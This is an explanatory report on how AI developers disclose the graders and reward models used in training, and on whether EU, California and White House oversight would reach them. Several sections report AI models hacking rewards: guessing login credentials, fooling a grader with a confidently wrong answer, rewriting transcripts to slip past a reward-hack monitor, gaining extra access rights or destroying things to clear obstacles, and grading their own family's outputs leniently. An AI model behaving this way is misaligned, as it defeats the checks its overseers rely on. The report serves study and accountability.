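Such a change could have happened without the error, because GPT-6 Astra also became better at controlling its reasoning, even though OpenAI believes there was little or no direct grading of that reasoning. To isolate the error's effect, Anthropic would have to repeat part of the training with the error corrected and compare the two models.

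### An incentive from several models ago

Old rewards may also have influenced Mythos Preview's reasoning through its training data. Early in training, Anthropic fine-tuned the model on transcripts from earlier Claude models. Those models had learned from transcripts of still earlier ones, going back to models trained with "some incentives to minimize harmful content in reasoning strings".

A reward that Anthropic no longer uses could therefore still affect how its models reason. For example, if each generation kept 70% of a habit, about a third of it would remain after three generations. Anthropic doesn't give a measurement, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

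OpenAI suspected a similar route for its models' goblins, but in that case the original reward may still have been in use. In Anthropic's case, the old incentive and the new model are several generations apart, and Anthropic names the transcripts as the main indirect incentive that it knows of. Some of the filters that selected training examples from older models' transcripts had access to the reasoning, so they may also have favoured transcripts with a certain kind of reasoning, even though they gave no reward.

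### How Anthropic looks for faulty rewards

Before training, Anthropic checks its environments for ways to earn a reward without doing the task, and for prompts that ask for one thing while the reward favours another. An environment is a simulated setting for a task, together with whatever scores the result. Anthropic found and fixed many problems this way for Mythos Preview. It hasn't measured how many the check misses, but it knows some faulty environments got through.

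According to the September card, for example, Anthropic found while training Mythos 5.1 that some computer-use environments had rewarded the model for guessing login credentials. Related reward hacking then appeared in environments that weren't part of the training. Anthropic audited every environment in the computer-use set and removed the faulty ones from future runs.

This is a documented change to how the next model's work will be scored. It came too late to keep credential guessing out of Mythos 5.1, although that model cheated successfully in its training environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent Claude model. Anthropic would also have to keep examples of credential guessing out of later fine-tuning data, which it already screens with the tools it uses to monitor reinforcement learning.

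Anthropic tested those tools on a varied set of known reward hacks. They caught about 90% of the hacks, each often enough to be rated a severe issue. In one of the hacks they missed, a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepted it. In such a case the monitor is a poor check on the grader, because both miss the same hack.

In a harder test, Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of reward hacks to make them less suspicious. With one attempt, the model got none of the tested hacks below the threshold for a severe issue. When it could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it succeeded with about 40% of the hacks.

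Anthropic calls the second set-up unrealistically adversarial because it doesn't train its models against this monitor. But the result supports keeping monitors out of the reward, since reinforcement learning would give the policy many thousands of attempts instead of 50.

### Rewards added during development

Anthropic also changed the rewards during Mythos Preview's development. After observing an early version at work inside the company, it added environments that tempted the model to give itself extra access rights, destroy things to get around an obstacle or go far beyond the task, and penalised the model when it did so. In some, the transcript began with the bad behaviour already under way, so that the model learned to admit what had gone wrong and avoid making it worse.

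These environments gave no reward for finishing the task. Suppose, as an invented example, that finishing earns 1 point, the model can finish only by taking a forbidden shortcut, and the grader catches the shortcut 30% of the time and deducts 2 points. The shortcut earns 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4 points on average, while stopping and explaining the problem earns zero. Training would favour the shortcut, and more so as the model got better at hiding it. Without the point for finishing, the shortcut would average −0.6 points, and even a perfectly hidden shortcut would earn no more than stopping.

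Anthropic built the environments without repeatedly testing them against its evaluations, and deliberately made them different from those evaluations to keep the results informative. A model trained on something close to a test can pass it without behaving better elsewhere.

Anthropic also found in testing that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, the first model to do so since Opus 4.7. This would matter if Anthropic had its current model grade the next one, but Anthropic doesn't say in that finding whether Mythos 5.1 grades anything in training.

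### A safety argument that depends on continuity

Anthropic bases part of its case for the safety of Mythos Preview on the model's similarity to older ones. It argues that it would have seen warning signs if earlier Claude models had been pursuing harmful goals, and that a similar training process should again produce a model without such goals. Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was so much more capable than Opus 4.6.

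The argument depends on how much of the training stayed the same, and the graders are an important part of that. Experience with older models is more relevant to the new model if Anthropic kept its preference models, or retrained them in the same way, than if it replaced them. But keeping a grader also keeps its errors, including any that were too subtle to cause visible trouble in a weaker policy.

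Anthropic says the comparison still holds for the aspects of development that matter most for alignment. It redacted some text at this point "for intellectual property protection". Readers of the public version can't tell whether the graders are among those aspects, or how they have changed.

Anthropic gives two general reasons for such cuts: the text could help people misuse its models, or it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Employees can read the full version, and Anthropic planned to show it to some outside reviewers and ask whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic marked similar cuts in its accounts of the environment checks and of the error that exposed the reasoning.

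The second reason is somewhat convincing for graders, since a good preference model is expensive to build and a competitor could learn from a detailed account of how it was made. It is less convincing for facts such as whether Anthropic retrained a preference model for a new release. NVIDIA has published that kind of information, along with the weights, for several of its models.

### Google: kinds of data, without a grader

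Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists instruction tuning data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data as the contents of the model's post-training dataset. Google describes the post-training data for Gemma 4, one of its open models, in almost the same words.

The wording fits many methods. Google could use human preferences to train a reward model, or to train the policy directly, as Meta did with DPO for Llama 3. "Reinforcement learning data" could mean prompts with answers that a verifier can check, prompts with rubrics for a judge, or both. Google could also have switched graders between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 4 without changing the description.

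Anyone can download Gemma's weights and test how the model behaves, but the weights don't show what scored its answers during training.

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists seven cards published or updated between 26 August and 5 November 2026, including one for Gemini 4 Argon. Google DeepMind calls the cards simple, structured overviews. That format suits a customer choosing a model better than it suits someone tracing a grader through several releases, who would need each card to list what had changed since the previous one.

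### xAI: reasoning models as reward models

xAI, the company behind the Grok models and now part of SpaceX, was more specific about Grok 4.1 in 2025. xAI reused the reinforcement learning infrastructure from Grok 4 but applied it to the new model's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment. No verifier can score these qualities, so xAI developed methods for using "frontier agentic reasoning models as reward models".

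According to the announcement, xAI therefore changed its grading between releases and reused the system around it. When introducing the method, xAI doesn't name the scoring models or say whether it trained them as graders or only prompted them as judges.

Grok 4 may have scored its own successor. Qwen3's older judge had reference answers, but a model judging personality has to rely on its rubric and its own preferences.

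DeepSeek's results with R1 as a judge suggest that skill at reasoning may not help a model much in judging chat. An agentic judge could perhaps search for information or run code first, which would help it check whether an answer is accurate but would be of little use for deciding whether a joke is funny.

The training section of Microsoft's catalogue entry for a later model, *Grok 4.2 Reasoning*, lists the pre-training data sources as public internet data, third-party data, data from users and contractors, and data that xAI generated. According to the entry, the provider hasn't supplied information on the model architecture. The listed data sources don't show whether xAI again used reasoning models as reward models.

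### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to write technical documentation. In the May 2024 text (European Union, 2024), this documentation includes the training methods, the key design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for".

That wording doesn't mention reward models, but it could easily cover them. In reinforcement learning, the model literally optimises the grader's score. Deciding whether to keep or replace an old reward model also looks like a key design choice, and the Act requires the reasons for such choices.

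A developer could still give a much less informative answer, such as that it trained the model with reinforcement learning to be helpful and safe, which would be true of nearly every model. The European Union's *Annex XI*, which contains the list, requires information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". This wording probably means regulators can expect more detail about a large Claude or Gemini model than about a small one, but it leaves room for argument about how much is enough.

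The public doesn't see this documentation. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, developers have to keep it up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. Companies that build products on a model receive a separate set of information, set out in the European Commission's *Annex XII*.

The EU's Code of Practice turns these duties into commitments that developers can sign. Signatories to its transparency chapter promise to draw up documentation for their models and keep it current (European Commission, 2025). Anthropic's September card lists the Code among the regimes its compliance framework covers.

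If developers answer in detail, the AI Office could compare the documentation for successive models and see which graders had changed. But it would have to ask for both sets and know enough about reward models to notice a vague answer.

The Act also makes some exceptions for open-source models, so developers that release their weights may have to give regulators less documentation than Anthropic does. Several of them, including NVIDIA and DeepSeek, have still published far more about their graders than Anthropic has.

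### California's law and the transparency index

The same framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). Anthropic says the framework documents how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks. A reward that taught a model to break into computers would presumably belong in such an assessment. Routine retraining of a preference model probably wouldn't, unless Anthropic thought the retraining had created a new risk.

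The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scores companies on what they disclose voluntarily. One question is how a developer acquired its data, with a list of categories for the answer. In the index's own example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer should report both human annotation and model-generated data if people labelled their preferences between a model's outputs.

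Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* (December 2025) marks Google "Not disclosed" on this question. Google hadn't described its methods using the index's categories, and because it wrote "for example", it was unclear whether its list was complete.

A passing answer would have told readers little about graders. Google could have passed by naming every category of data source that applied, without saying whether it had trained a reward model on the preference data or how old that reward model was. Google already discloses in the Gemini 3 Pro card that it uses human-preference data, so on this point a pass would mainly have confirmed that its list of data sources was complete.

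### Would the White House audits reach graders?

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the agreement is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding.

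The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four commitments. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", and an internal team will make sure this monitoring works. An outside auditor will assess whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and a board committee will receive the reports.

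The commitments don't mention reward models or any other grader, but they cover monitoring during training, which could lead an auditor to the graders indirectly. Anthropic's environment checks and its monitor for reward hacking both look like the kind of controls the accord describes. An auditor could plant known reward hacks in a set of training episodes and count how many the monitor caught, as Anthropic did. Any misses could reveal faults in a grader as well as in the monitor.

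An auditor could also finish the audit without learning much about grader lineage. A preference model helps produce the behaviour that the controls are supposed to monitor, but it isn't obviously a control itself. If the monitoring worked well, the auditor would have no clear reason to ask when the company last retrained the preference model or what data it used.

The audits may also cover only some subjects. The accord's examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into computer systems. The rewards for guessing credentials would fall within that range, but it is less clear whether an auditor would have examined the rewards behind GPT-4o's flattery or the goblins.

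Much therefore depends on how each company defines its controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. One company could include tests of its training graders and another could leave them out, and both could say their auditors had approved their controls.

According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have since agreed to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and a company that wanted its auditor to examine graders could include graders in these standards. The board committees will aim to meet by the same date, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.
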